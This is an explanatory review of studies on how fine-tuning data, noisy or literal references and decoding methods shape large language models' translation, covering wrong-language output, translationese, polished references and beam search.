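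Zhu and colleagues suggest that the model misread the task as producing English. Every prompt in the training set named English as the target, so a model could ignore the name without any increase in its training loss. At least three rules for choosing the output language fit such data:

| Rule for the output language | German to English | English to German | German to Czech |
|---|---|---|---|
| The language named in the prompt | English | German | Czech |
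| Always English | English | English | English |
| English, unless the source is English | English | German | English |

Under the "always English" rule, the correct response to an English source sentence is the sentence itself, which would explain the copying.

The data alone can't explain why the model learned this rule. English-to-German pairs fit "always write German" just as well, yet the version trained on them got only slightly worse at translating English into other languages. Its scores into English fell more noticeably, but much less than the into-English versions' scores fell in the other direction. Since the training sets are ambiguous in the same way, the difference probably comes from the model's strong preference for English after pre-training. Lasnier and colleagues found a similar asymmetry inside Gemma. When they switched off 1% of the heads that mattered for output language,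 the model could no longer keep to the target language when translating out of English, but it still wrote English when translating into English.

This raises the possibility that the model learned no rule from fine-tuning and just defaulted to English. *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models* (2025) reports that Llama 3 8B, without multilingual instruction tuning, often switches to an unintended language, mostly English, in the middle of a response. Zhu and colleagues did not measure how Llama-2 translated from an instruction alone before fine-tuning, because it tended to keep writing after the translation ended, so their results don't show how much of the problem existed before fine-tuning.

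Liu and Niehues (2025), in *Conditions for Catastrophic Forgetting in Multilingual Translation*, fine-tuned the instruction-tuned Llama 3 8B on 117,000 pairs that matched English with five other languages in both directions. This training set rules out "always English", since half the directions have another target, but it is still consistent with the last rule in the table. They then tested pairs such as German to Czech, whose languages had both appeared in training but never with each other. The share of outputs in the right language was 85.1% before fine-tuning and 22.1% after it. So fine-tuning can create the problem as well as leave an existing one in place.

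The model may still have been able to translate between these languages. When Liu and Niehues trained on the same translations but wrote the instructions in the target language instead of English, 82.0% of the outputs were in the right language. COMET on these pairs rose to 70.9, compared with 57.2 with English instructions and 63.8 before fine-tuning. One possible reason is that a whole instruction in Czech is a much more obvious cue than the word "Czech" in an English sentence, which would make the intended rule easier to learn. The problem also depends on the model, since Qwen2.5 7B showed little forgetting on the same data.

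Fine-tuning on more varied translation directions helps a model translate into the language named in the prompt. Stap and Monz (2025) tested this in *The Effect of Language Diversity When Fine-Tuning Large Language Models for Translation*, using Tower 7B, a version of Llama 2 with extra multilingual pre-training. Before fine-tuning, 65% of its translations among six less-supported languages came out in the wrong language. Fine-tuning on all 30 directions among six other languages cut this to 31%, although none of the tested languages was in the fine-tuning data. Fine-tuning on all 132 directions among the twelve languages eliminated these errors. LoRA and weight decay, which restrict how far the weights can move, brought no comparable gain, since they leave the examples unchanged and the same rules still fit the data.

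Training in one direction has a different effect on a model that can't yet translate. Qorib, Li and Ng (2025), in *Just Go Parallel*, trained a 1.1-billion-parameter model on mostly English text, then on about 2 billion tokens of translations in a single direction. The version trained from Indonesian to English scored 41.9 in that direction on BLEU, which measures word sequences shared with a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. In the reverse direction it scored 0.02, below the 2.5 of a model that had seen no added translations, and five examples in the prompt made almost no difference. The failed outputs were often nonsense. This model had to learn to translate from the training pairs, and it learned only one direction. It was also trained on far more data than Zhu and colleagues' 1,024 pairs, which may have damaged other abilities.

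### One target for many sources

Fine-tuning can make translation into English worse. In *NiuTrans.LMT*, Luo, Xu and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned recent models on sentences that existed in up to 60 languages, using each pair in both directions. Translation out of English and Chinese improved as expected, but translation into them got worse. For Qwen3 4B and well-resourced languages, COMET scores for translation into Chinese fell from 85.4 to 73.6, and into English from 85.9 to 83.8. The outputs were fluent but unfaithful to the source.

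In such data, the same English or Chinese sentence is the correct translation of dozens of different source sentences. Luo, Xu and colleagues argue that the model learns to produce these frequent sentences without properly using the source. In support, they found that the damage grew as they added languages. It disappeared when they took the pairs for translating into English and Chinese from a separate collection, or when they kept only 5% of the repeated pairs. Keeping only 5% raised Qwen3 4B's scores to 86.6 into Chinese and 87.5 into English. Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B showed the same pattern.

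Stap and Monz also trained on sentences shared across languages and saw no such collapse. They used twelve languages, so each sentence was the target for at most eleven sources, which may have been too few for the model to learn the shortcut.

### Word-for-word targets

In their noise experiments, Zhu and colleagues replaced one side of every training pair with machine output. For sentence noise, they ran whole English sentences through a translation system. For word noise, they fed the system one word at a time and joined the results. The machine output was in German or Hausa, and they used it as either the source or the target, with training sets of 32 and 1,024 pairs.

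Word noise in German targets did the most damage. The table shows how three models, each trained on 1,024 English-to-German pairs, translated into English. The human reference translations were "That really bothers me, I must say" and "So that such a thing won't happen again".

| German side of the training pairs | *Das finde ich ehrlich gesagt sehr ärgerlich* | 以免再次发生这样的事情 |
|---|---|---|
| Human translation | I find that really annoying. | Let's not let it happen again. |
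| Sentence noise | I find that honestly very annoying. | In order not to happen again. |
| Word noise | The find I honestly said very annoying. | Avoid again happen this way. |

*Das* can mean "the" or "that". The last model translated it as "the", which makes no sense in this sentence, and kept the German word order.

The word-noise model was fine-tuned only on English sources paired with bad German translations, which put German words in English order. Both "write German in English word order" and "replace each word with its equivalent" fit those pairs. Only the second rule applies to translation into English, where it would put English words in German or Chinese order. The actual output was close to this, so the model had learned something more general than a set of German mistakes. Zhu and colleagues report literal translations in many test cases across directions, but they give examples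 and average scores rather than a count.

Noise on the source side did much less harm. At least part of the reason is that the training loss counts only the target tokens. When the source is garbled and the target is good English, the model still learns to produce good English, and must get past errors in the input to do so. (Zhu and colleagues write the reverse in one appendix sentence about BLEU. It is probably a slip, since it conflicts with their main results.)

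Noisy Hausa targets did less damage than noisy German ones, especially for translation out of English. Zhu and colleagues think Llama-2 had learned too little Hausa to detect and imitate the flaws. In terms of extractability, a word-for-word rendering is easier to detect in a language the model has learned well. This explanation is plausible, but the comparison covers only two languages, which also differ in grammar and in how well the translation system handles them.

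Models trained to translate noisy source text into English often translated out of English better than models trained on clean source text, most clearly with Hausa. Zhu and colleagues suggest that the noise weakened the "produce English" interpretation of the task, but they did not test how. Perhaps the model learned less from the noisy pairs and so kept more of its earlier behaviour. Comparing it with a model trained on clean pairs for fewer steps would help to check this.

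### Random errors and systematic ones

These noise results come from a single 2023 model, and Zhu and colleagues updated all of its weights. *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning* (2026) comes closest to a follow-up. It covers Llama-2 7B again, along with two smaller models, and uses LoRA for all but the smallest. The translation task had 20,000 English–French pairs. In up to 40% of them, the experimenters either replaced the French reference with an unrelated sentence or put typing or grammar errors into the English source. In one example, "Swimming at night is dangerous" got a French sentence about the strawberry season. These are the BLEU scores at 40%:

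| Model | Clean data | Unrelated references | Typing errors in source | Grammar errors in source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 (124 million parameters) | 5.1 | 1.8 | 4.8 | 5.0 |
| Qwen2 (0.5 billion) | 44.8 | 42.7 | 44.5 | 44.2 |
| Llama-2 (7 billion) | 52.0 | 50.4 | 52.0 | 52.7 |

Bad targets again did more harm than bad sources, but the two kinds of noise weren't equally severe. An unrelated reference ruins the whole pair, while the typing errors in the sources changed one character in about a tenth of the words. An unrelated source sentence would have ruined the pair just as much.

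Llama-2's small loss is more informative. The model lost only 1.6 BLEU points with two in five references completely wrong, whereas Zhu and colleagues saw noise lower translation quality after just 32 pairs. They corrupted every pair, which accounts for some of the difference. Another likely reason is that word-for-word targets all follow the same simple rule, which the model can learn in place of translation. No rule predicts which unrelated sentence will appear as a random reference, so the model has no alternative task to learn. If that is right, a dataset with many random errors could be safer than one with a few consistent patterns of error, but nobody seems to have compared the two at equal error rates.

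The 2026 study also compared the internals of models trained on clean and on noisy data, layer by layer. Attention patterns changed little. The internal representations usually differed most in the later layers, where the correct answer is also easiest to read out, although the Qwen2 translation model was an exception. These measurements show where the models changed but can't establish which rule a model follows. Differences of one or two BLEU points in the translation scores may be chance, because the experimenters did not repeat the translation runs with different random seeds. When they did so for a sentiment task on Llama-2 with 40% of the labels wrong, accuracy was 95.7%, 83.5% or 27.2%, depending on the seed.

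### Wrong examples in a prompt

Fine-tuning on one direction carries over to many others, but examples in a prompt do not. Zhu and colleagues gave the original Llama-2 7B three examples in one direction and asked for a translation in the same or another direction. The COMET scores were:

| Direction of the three examples | Asked for German to English | Asked for English to German |
|---|---|---|
| German to English | 75.0 | 45.5 |
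| English to German | 44.4 | 69.8 |
| Chinese to English | 54.8 | 49.2 |
| English to Chinese | 56.9 | 59.5 |
| German to French | 64.6 | 61.8 |
| French to German | 57.1 | 66.0 |

Chinese-to-English examples in the prompt lowered the score by 20 points when the request was German to English, while fine-tuning on 1,024 such pairs barely lowered it. Adding more mismatched examples to the prompt could lower it further. The model scored 56.0 on German to English with one English-to-German example and 44.4 with three. Zhu and colleagues found no clear pattern in the errors, which included stray Chinese characters, emojis and times of day. The prompt examples therefore seem to have confused the model without teaching it a different rule. This may be particular to a base model with no instruction tuning.

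Noise has a similar effect in prompts and in fine-tuning. In *Dissecting In-Context Learning of Translations in GPTs*, Raunak, Awadalla and Menezes (2023) scrambled the word order of either the source or the target sentences in the examples given to several GPT models. On English-to-German translation, GPT-3.5 Turbo Instruct scored 34.2 with intact examples, 35.2 with scrambled sources and 25.5 with scrambled targets on COMET-QE, a version of COMET that needs no reference translation.

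Examples in a prompt don't contribute to the training loss, so that loss can't be the only reason targets matter more. Raunak and colleagues conclude that the model uses the targets mainly as samples of the kind of text it should produce. They suggest that sentences originally written in the target language might therefore make better examples than translations into it, but they did not test this.

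## Why do human reference translations teach models to translate too literally?

Developers often fine-tune translation models on human translations, which tend to stay close to the wording of the source. A model trained on these translations can learn to write the same kind of text. Li and colleagues tested this explanation in *Lost in Literalism* by looking for translationese in the outputs of several models and in a common training set, then retraining models on less literal references. The retraining experiment is good evidence that the wording of the references matters, though it doesn't show that this wording is the only cause.

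### How literal the outputs were

Li and colleagues collected 200 English documents (news, scientific papers, Wikipedia articles and Quora posts) and 100 German ones (news and Quora posts). Five models translated the English documents into Chinese and the German ones into English. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 used three prompts each, which produced nine translations of each document, or 1,800 English–Chinese and 900 German–English translations in total.

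Three expert translators marked passages that contained translationese. They saw the nine versions of each document together, in random order and without the names of the models. Some of the marked passages kept the structure of the source sentence, such as "This is not acceptable, finds the Italian government", which has German word order. Others were literal phrases, such as "gain more quality of life" where English speakers would say "improve the quality of life". Structural problems were about twice as common as literal phrases in the Chinese translations and five times as common in the English ones.

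The translationese span ratio (TSR) is the share of a document's length that the translators marked, averaged over the three of them:

$$\text{TSR}(d) = \frac{1}{3}\sum_{a=1}^{3} \frac{\text{length of the passages that translator } a \text{ marked in } d}{\text{length of } d}$$

If they marked 30, 40 and 60 words of a 200-word translation, the ratios would be 0.15, 0.20 and 0.30, and the TSR about 0.22. Li and colleagues count a document as having significant translationese if its TSR is above 0.2. (One sentence in the paper describes a TSR of 0.2 as meaning that 20% of documents have translationese, which doesn't match this definition.)

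| Model and prompt | English–Chinese: documents above 0.2 | Average TSR | German–English: documents above 0.2 | Average TSR |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ALMA 7B | 39% | 0.19 | 57% | 0.23 |
| ALMA 13B | 36% | 0.18 | 59% | 0.23 |
| Mistral 7B | 76% | 0.32 | 53% | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5, plain prompt | 52% | 0.22 | 53% | 0.21 |
| GPT-3.5, style prompt | 55% | 0.23 | 50% | 0.22 |
| GPT-3.5, polishing | 44% | 0.20 | 43% | 0.20 |
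| GPT-4, plain prompt | 43% | 0.20 | 50% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4, style prompt | 35% | 0.17 | 53% | 0.21 |
| GPT-4, polishing | 25% | 0.14 | 42% | 0.19 |

Most of the averages are close to 0.2, so a small change in the ratio can move many documents across the threshold. When GPT-4 polished its German–English translations, the average TSR fell only from 0.21 to 0.19, but the share of documents above the threshold fell from 50% to 42%.

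These rates alone don't show that training on human references makes a model translate literally. The ALMA models were trained on such references, yet with the plain prompt they had the lowest rates in English–Chinese and the highest in German–English. They had also been through preference training, and OpenAI has not published the data behind GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so comparing the models can't isolate the effect of human references.

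### Translating and polishing

Comparing prompts within one model is more informative, because the weights stay the same. The plain prompt was only a request for a translation. The style prompt also required the translation to be fluent and accurate and to conform to typical expressions and style in the target language. The polishing prompt had the same requirements, but for a revision of the model's own earlier translation.

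The style prompt lowered the share of documents above the threshold in two of the four comparisons and raised it in the other two. Polishing lowered it in all four, by 8 to 18 percentage points. Li and colleagues illustrate the contrast with GPT-4, whose share rose from 50% to 53% with the style prompt and fell from 43% to 25% with polishing. But these figures come from different language pairs. The rise was in German–English and the fall was in English–Chinese, where the style prompt also lowered the share, to 35%.

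GPT-4 wrote more natural Chinese when asked to polish than when asked to translate, even though both prompts described the desired style in the same way, so a lack of ability or instructions can't explain the whole difference. Li and colleagues conclude that the word "translate" leads the model to write literally and the word "polish" doesn't. On this view, the model learned what "translate" means from training examples with that label, many of which were literal. Kunz, Jarochenko and Bollmann (2026) found in *A Dataset for Probing Translationese Preferences in English-to-Swedish Translation* that exposure to the source sentence can also make models favour literal wording, but the polishing prompt included the source too, so exposure alone can't explain the difference.

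However, polishing also gives the model a second attempt, which could help whatever the task is called. In *Please Translate Again*, Wu, Aycock and Monz (2025) asked two models to translate a text and then translate it again "to make it better". On whole documents, the second translation raised the average COMET score from 81.7 to 83.8 for GPT-4o mini and from 83.4 to 84.9 for Gemini 2.0 Flash. On shorter segments, GPT-4o mini gained about a point and Gemini did not improve.

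So a second pass can improve a translation even when the prompt still says "translate". Wu and colleagues scored general quality but not naturalness, so we can't tell from their results how much of the drop in translationese came from the second pass. To find out, translators would also have to mark the literal passages in "translate again" outputs. Without that comparison, the prompt results suggest that models learned a particular interpretation of "translate", but don't establish it.

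### Literal wording in the references

Li and colleagues next had the translators examine a sample of 500 pairs from ALMA's training data. These pairs come from the WMT competitions and from Flores-200, another collection made for testing translation systems. The TSR was above 0.2 in 40.4% of the English–Chinese references and 34.2% of the German–English ones.

A single awkward phrase can take up a fifth of a sentence, so these figures aren't comparable with the rates for whole documents. The audit also had no baseline, because the translators did not mark sentences that Chinese or English authors had written themselves. They might have objected to some of those too.

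Valentini, Wright and colleagues (2026) found further evidence that human translations differ from original writing in regular ways. In *An Investigation of Translationese in the Generations of Multilingual Large Language Models*, they trained classifiers on speeches from the European Parliament, using features such as the frequency of common words and sequences of parts of speech. Given about 2,000 tokens of German, the classifier distinguished human translations from originals 99.8% of the time. One clue was the word *auch* ("also"), which is more frequent in original German. On a smaller collection restricted to confirmed native speakers, accuracy was 96.7% for German and 88.5% for Spanish. A model trained on human translations can learn patterns like these.

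Literal translation may also be the easier pattern to learn. In *Translationese-index*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had large language models write a literal and an idiomatic Chinese translation of each English passage. They then fine-tuned one small model on the literal translations and another on the idiomatic ones. The training loss was lower on the literal translations, probably because their wording is easier to predict from the source.

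The literal references don't have to be in the majority to have an effect. Suppose that 40% of the references use the literal verb in sentences like "cats suffer night blindness", and the pre-trained model gives that verb a probability of only 0.1. (Both numbers are invented.) If $p$ is the model's probability for the literal verb and the natural verb gets the rest, the average loss at this position is

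$$-0.4 \ln p - 0.6 \ln(1-p)$$

which is lowest at $p = 0.4$. Training therefore pushes the literal verb from 0.1 towards 0.4, even though most of the references use the natural one.

Human references vary in how literal they are. Neither consistently literal nor consistently natural translation fits them all, so the model learns to imitate the mixture. The natural references therefore can't rule out literal translation the way ten examples ruled out a shortcut for RoBERTa-base.

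### Retraining on polished references

If literal references cause literal outputs, less literal references should reduce the problem. Li and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B with LoRA on 31,621 English–Chinese and German–English pairs from ALMA's training data. They made three versions of the training set with the same source sentences. One kept the human references, another used GPT-4's own translations, and the third used the human references polished by GPT-4.

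Their main automatic measure was perplexity. For a translation with tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$, it is

$$\text{PPL}(y) = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})\right)$$

where Llama 3.1 8B supplies the probabilities without seeing the source. A perplexity of 100 means that the model was as uncertain, on average, as if it had been choosing among 100 equally likely tokens. "Gain more quality of life" has a perplexity of 620.5, and "improve the quality of life" has 27.6.

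They also measured lexical density, which is the share of nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs among all words, and the difference in length between source and translation as a fraction of the source's length. Literal translations tend to score low on both. COMET-QE served as the measure of overall quality because the test references might contain translationese themselves. Finally, the three translators ranked the models' outputs from 1 (most natural) to 3. These are the results for Llama, with the first three measures taken on single sentences:

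| Measure | Direction | Human references | GPT-4 translations | Polished references |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Perplexity (lower is better) | English–Chinese | 103.3 | 104.9 | 90.0 |
| | German–English | 84.2 | 88.1 | 72.7 |
| Lexical density | English–Chinese | 0.500 | 0.503 | 0.514 |
| | German–English | 0.415 | 0.415 | 0.419 |
| Length difference | English–Chinese | 0.377 | 0.406 | 0.466 |
| | German–English | 0.150 | 0.153 | 0.165 |
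| COMET-QE | English–Chinese | 80.0 | 81.5 | 81.8 |
| | German–English | 80.5 | 81.2 | 81.0 |
| Average human rank (lower is better) | English–Chinese | 2.3 | 2.2 | 1.4 |
| | German–English | 2.3 | 2.0 | 1.7 |

Training on polished references gave the most natural translations by every measure of naturalness in this table. Qwen's results were similar, except that the length difference for German–English documents fell slightly, from 0.077 to 0.073. Li and colleagues nevertheless write that polishing improved all the automatic measures.

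GPT-4's direct translations serve as a control. If the gain had come from GPT-4's greater knowledge or from the regularity of machine-written text, they should have helped about as much as its polished references. They raised COMET-QE by a similar amount but did not lower perplexity on single sentences. The improvement in overall quality may therefore come from using GPT-4 at all, while most of the improvement in naturalness comes from having it polish the references. In German–English, though, the direct translations produced half of the improvement in human rank.

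The control does not show why polishing has an advantage. A polished reference combines the work of a human translator and GPT-4, and GPT-4 had a draft to improve. Training on translations that GPT-4 both wrote and polished would test whether the human draft matters. To test whether the word "polish" matters, a model could be trained on GPT-4's second attempts at translating.

One German sentence in the test data praises the authenticity of some guitar amplifiers, saying that they *warten mit einer Authentizität auf*. The verb *aufwarten* means "to offer" when used with *mit*. German puts the prefix *auf* at the end of the clause here, so the rest of the verb looks like *warten*, "to wait".

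| Training targets | Translation of the phrase |
|---|---|
| Human references | wait with an authenticity that is absolutely staggering |
| GPT-4 translations | offer an authenticity that is absolutely impressive |
| Polished references | deliver a level of authenticity that is truly astounding |

The model trained on human references translated the verb as if *auf* weren't there and got the meaning wrong. The model trained on GPT-4 translations got the verb right but kept "an authenticity", which follows the German and is awkward in English. Only the model trained on polished references changed the noun phrase. These outputs match the scores, where GPT-4's translations improved accuracy and polished references improved both accuracy and phrasing, but Li and colleagues chose this example to illustrate their result.

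They also trained Llama to translate from English into four more languages. Polished references lowered perplexity from 27.0 to 24.9 for Icelandic, 59.9 to 50.9 for Czech, 56.5 to 44.0 for German and 42.8 to 35.9 for Russian. The paper's text gives 40.0 for German, but only 44.0 is consistent with its reported average drop of 7.6. COMET-QE scores rose for all four languages, including by 3.5 points for Icelandic. This experiment had no GPT-4 translation control, so GPT-4's better knowledge of the languages could account for some of these gains.

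Later work on novels and stories is consistent with this. In *Better Literary Translation*, Lin, Zhu and colleagues (2026) had a large model repeatedly revise English–Chinese translations, with separate prompts for fluency and for literary effect. Fine-tuning Qwen3 8B on the revised references instead of the dataset's original ones raised its score by 8.65 points on a 100-point scale. Another language model scored the translations on overall literary quality, so this is evidence about the value of better references more than about literalness.

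### Leaving out the least natural references

Ranking the references by perplexity and dropping those with the highest perplexity before training is cheaper than polishing 31,621 references with GPT-4. When Li and colleagues did this with Llama 3.1 8B, the translations became steadily more natural as they removed up to 40% of the references. Removing 20% improved both perplexity and COMET-QE, while removing too many made both worse. The COMET-QE scores differed by only about a point at most.

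Li and colleagues did not compare this with removing the same number of references at random, so the harm from heavy filtering could come from having either less data or a narrower selection. The amount of data seems the less likely reason, because Zhu and colleagues found that a model needs few pairs to translate well, and removing 80% would still leave more than 5,000. A perplexity filter also removes good translations that contain rare names or technical terms, since these are hard to predict too.

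The result is somewhat circular. Selecting training text for low perplexity should lower the perplexity of the outputs, whether or not readers would find them more natural. Li and colleagues report human rankings for the polished references but not for the filtered ones.

### Does lower perplexity mean more natural text?

Perplexity correlates only weakly with the translators' judgements. Its correlation with the TSR was 0.34 for English–Chinese documents and 0.21 for German–English ones, so it accounts for about 12% and 4% of the variation in TSR between documents. That may be enough for comparing averages over a large test set, but perplexity is a poor guide to how the translators would judge any one translation.

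The measure also rewards predictable text. A stock phrase can have a lower perplexity than a striking but natural one, and a common sentence unrelated to the source would score very well. Flamich, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *You Cannot Feed Two Birds with One Score*, therefore define naturalness by comparison with native writing. A system is perfectly natural if nobody can reliably distinguish its outputs, taken together, from text originally written in the target language. By this definition, outputs that are more predictable than native text are also unnatural.

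Flamich and colleagues found that German news articles had a lower perplexity than the output of every English–German system they examined, so for those systems a lower perplexity did mean a closer match to native text. The same may hold for the models that Li and colleagues trained, but they give no perplexities for original Chinese or English documents, so we can't tell how close the polished models' output came to native text, or whether its perplexity fell below that of native text.

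Blandness doesn't explain the whole result. The models trained on polished references used a larger share of content words, and the translators preferred these models' outputs without seeing perplexity scores. The translators' ranking also shows that the improvement isn't just an artifact of measuring perplexity with Llama 3.1 8B, which was also one of the two models trained.

That overlap matters more for another of Li and colleagues' comparisons. They had GPT-4 polish the outputs of the models trained on human references, and this lowered perplexity less than training on polished references did. They take this as further evidence that translationese comes mainly from training. But a small model's own wording may be easier for Llama to predict than GPT-4's edits, and this comparison had no human rankings.

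The choice of scoring model can even reverse a result. Liu and colleagues used their two small models, which did see the source, to score new translations. The one trained on idiomatic translations still gave the literal version a higher probability in roughly 70 to 75% of random pairs. They avoid the problem by subtracting one model's score from the other's:

$$\text{T-index}(y \mid x) = \log P_{\text{literal}}(y \mid x) - \log P_{\text{idiomatic}}(y \mid x)$$

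A topic or rare name that makes a translation hard to predict should affect both models about equally and so mostly cancel out. On 150 ordinary machine translations, this index correlated at about 0.42 with human ratings of translationese. That correlation is still moderate, and the test used different texts from Li and colleagues', so it doesn't prove that the index is better than plain perplexity.

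### What polishing can cost

A more natural translation can be less faithful. Flamich and colleagues give the example of *Meine Lehrerin ist nett*. "My teacher is nice" is natural English but loses the information that the teacher is a woman, and "My female teacher is nice" keeps the information but sounds odd. They express the limit as the best accuracy that any translation system $Q$ can reach with a naturalness of at least $N$:

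$$A(N) = \max_{Q} \{\text{accuracy}(Q) : \text{naturalness}(Q) \geq N\}$$

This value can't rise as $N$ increases, because a stricter requirement leaves fewer systems to choose from. Flamich and colleagues argue that it will almost always fall at some point, since what counts as natural English doesn't depend on the language of the source. A system well below the limit can still improve in both accuracy and fluency. In the 2024 WMT competition, the two rose together among weaker systems, but among the best ones, higher accuracy tended to go with lower fluency.

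The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models in *Lost in Literalism* were probably well below the limit, which would explain why polishing raised both COMET-QE and naturalness. Even so, some of the sample outputs changed the meaning. The model trained on polished references changed an estimated 300 million viewers of a boxing match to more than 300 million. In a text about slugs that sit in full sun to feed, it left out the feeding and translated the slugs' predator, the Indian runner duck, as an "Indian land tortoise".

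The other models also made mistakes on the slug text. The model trained on GPT-4's direct translations produced "Indian leaf turtles", and the one trained on human references produced "cobbled paths" where the German has gravel. So these samples don't show that polishing causes more errors overall. The translators ranked the retrained models only for naturalness, so COMET-QE is the only systematic check on meaning. A small change to a number or a missing purpose clause might hardly affect that score. For legal or medical texts, someone would need to count such errors before relying on polished references.

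### Were the models less literal before fine-tuning?

The retraining experiment shows that polished references teach a less literal style than the original ones do. It compares only three ways of fine-tuning, and Li and colleagues did not measure how literally Llama and Qwen translated before fine-tuning, so it can't establish whether the original references made the models more literal than they already were.

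Stap, Hasler and colleagues (2024), in *The Fine-Tuning Paradox*, did compare translations before and after fine-tuning, and found that idiom translations stayed about as literal or became less so. They fine-tuned the 65-billion-parameter LLaMA on up to 89,000 human translations from WMT, much the same kind of data as ALMA's, and tested it on 1,000 passages with idioms in each of three translation directions. To measure literalness, they checked the output for literal renderings of the words in the idiom.

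Both results can be true. A word-for-word idiom is often plainly wrong, so professional translators avoid it, and a model fine-tuned on their references learns to do the same. Keeping the source's sentence structure usually gives a correct but stiff translation, and most of the passages that Li and colleagues' translators marked had this problem. LLaMA, a 2023 model, also had a lot to learn about idioms. Measuring one model's TSR before and after fine-tuning would test this explanation.

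Some of the literal style may come from pre-training. Valentini and colleagues had Gemini 2.0 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B write parliamentary speeches directly in German and Spanish. Their classifiers labelled 60.2% of Gemini's German texts and 56.6% of its Spanish texts as translations. For Llama, the figures were 37.6% and 34.7%. A native German speaker who read a small sample of single sentences flagged none of Gemini's, so the signs of translation may lie mostly in word frequencies that readers don't notice. The models may have learned these patterns from translated text in their pre-training data, or they may process other languages partly through English. Valentini and colleagues suggest that studying models with fully documented pre-training data could help distinguish these explanations.

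## What else makes machine translation literal?

Literal references are one cause of literal translation, but the output also depends on how the system picks words from the model's probabilities. Pre-training, later training and the contents of the prompt may matter too. *Testing the Deliteralization Hypothesis in Human and Machine Translation* (Marmonier, Bawden and Sagot, 2026) provides evidence on several of these causes. The study used 960 English passages from news, literature, social media and speech transcripts, and compared professional translations of each into 54 languages and regional varieties with the output of eight systems. Two were versions of NLLB, a dedicated translation system from 2022, and six were language models from the Qwen3, OLMo 3 and Gemma 4 families.

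### An index of literalness

Marmonier and colleagues combined six measures of how closely a translation follows its source. One compares the sequences of parts of speech in the source $s$ and the translation $h$:

$$\text{PosSim}(s,h) = \frac{2\,|\text{LCS}(P_s, P_h)|}{|P_s| + |P_h|}$$

$P_s$ and $P_h$ are the two sequences, and LCS is the longest series of tags that appears in both in the same order, with gaps allowed. Another measure, alignment density, is the number of links $A$ between matching words, divided by the length of the longer sentence:

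$$\text{Density}(s,h) = \frac{|A|}{\max(|s|, |h|)}$$

"It is raining cats and dogs outside" has seven words: pronoun, auxiliary, verb, noun, conjunction, noun, adverb. The literal French version, *Il pleut des chats et des chiens dehors*, has eight. It drops the auxiliary and adds two articles, so the sentences share six tags in order, and the part-of-speech similarity is 2 × 6 / (7 + 8) = 0.80. The French idiom, *Il pleut des cordes dehors* ("it is raining ropes outside"), has five words and shares four tags with the English, so the similarity is 2 × 4 / (7 + 5) = 0.67. Linking the matching words by hand gives six links for the literal version and three for the idiom, so the densities are 6/8 = 0.75 and 3/7 = 0.43.

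A third measure compares grammatical relations, and the other three compare embeddings, the lists of numbers a model uses to represent the meaning of a word or sentence. The index rescales each measure to run from 0 to 1 within each language pair, then takes a weighted average. A higher score means a more literal translation.

The weights come from a test on 163 English sentences with idioms, each with a literal and an idiomatic translation into one of nine languages. Marmonier and colleagues joined these sentences into longer passages to make 10,963 test cases. Whole-sentence embedding similarity was higher for the literal version in 99% of cases, and part-of-speech similarity was higher in 73%. On 436 pairs of real English–French translations, the six measures had correlations of between 0.25 and 0.59 with people's judgements of which translation was more literal.

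The embedding measures carry almost 60% of the weight, and they also fall when a translation loses some of the meaning, so a bad translation can look like a free one. To limit this, Marmonier and colleagues kept only translations with an error score of 5 or less on MetricX-24, an automatic measure that runs from 0 (best) to 25. The language models in the table ran with reasoning mode on.

| Translator | Literality index | Average error score before filtering | Translations kept |
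|---|---|---|---|
| Human professionals | 0.582 | 3.0 | 86% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 0.594 | 3.3 | 80% |
| Gemma 4 E4B (a smaller version) | 0.603 | 4.7 | 67% |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.603 | 10.5 | 29% |
| OLMo 3 32B before reinforcement learning | 0.610 | 10.1 | 28% |
| Qwen3 32B | 0.611 | 6.3 | 50% |
| Qwen3 8B | 0.617 | 8.1 | 37% |
| NLLB 600M, beam search | 0.619 | 8.5 | 33% |
| NLLB 600M, random sampling | 0.590 | 15.3 | 9% |

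Every system in the table was more literal than the professionals, though Gemma 4 31B came close and Qwen3 8B was about as literal as the older NLLB. Some of Qwen's gap to the professionals comes from languages it can barely write. Without reasoning, Qwen3 8B scored 0.737 for Zulu, compared with 0.449 for the human translations, perhaps because the few outputs that passed the filter kept a lot of English. Leaving out Zulu and the two varieties of Swahili reduces this model's gap from 0.041 to 0.031.

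### Picking the most probable translation

NLLB usually translates with beam search, which extends several partial translations at once, keeps the most probable ones at each step and returns the best complete one it finds. When Marmonier and colleagues instead drew each token at random according to the model's probabilities, the index fell from 0.619 to 0.590 for the 600-million-parameter version and from 0.615 to 0.583 for the 3.3-billion-parameter version. This made the larger model almost exactly as literal as the human translators.

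The translations also became much worse. Only 4,708 of the smaller model's 51,840 sampled translations passed the quality filter, compared with 16,943 from beam search. The two averages therefore cover different sentences, and the sampled translations that passed may be mostly short or easy ones.

Earlier work found the same effect without such a filter. Luo, Cherry and Foster (2024), in *To Diverge or Not to Diverge*, trained translation models from English into French, German and Chinese and analysed a million held-out sentences for each language. They counted how often a word and its translation had the same grammatical pattern:

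| Target language | Human translations | Beam search |
|---|---|---|
| French | 37.9% | 44.7% |
| German | 45.8% | 51.8% |
| Chinese | 21.2% | 22.6% |

With random sampling, the rate was lower than in the human translations for all three languages. So the models had learned to produce translations at least as free as those they were trained on, and beam search made their output more literal.

Always choosing the most probable translation can make a model more literal than its training data, because a sentence often has one literal rendering and many free ones. Suppose that 30% of the reference translations for some construction keep the English structure, and seven freer structures account for 10% each. A model that learned these proportions exactly would translate the construction literally 30% of the time if it sampled from them, but every time if it always picked the most probable structure.

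Luo and colleagues found that beam search increased literal renderings most where human translators used them about half the time. When translators nearly always choose the literal structure, its share can't rise much, and when they rarely choose it, it is less likely to be the most probable option. But beam search favoured literal structures even where they were uncommon, and Luo and colleagues suspect that the design of translation models is partly responsible.

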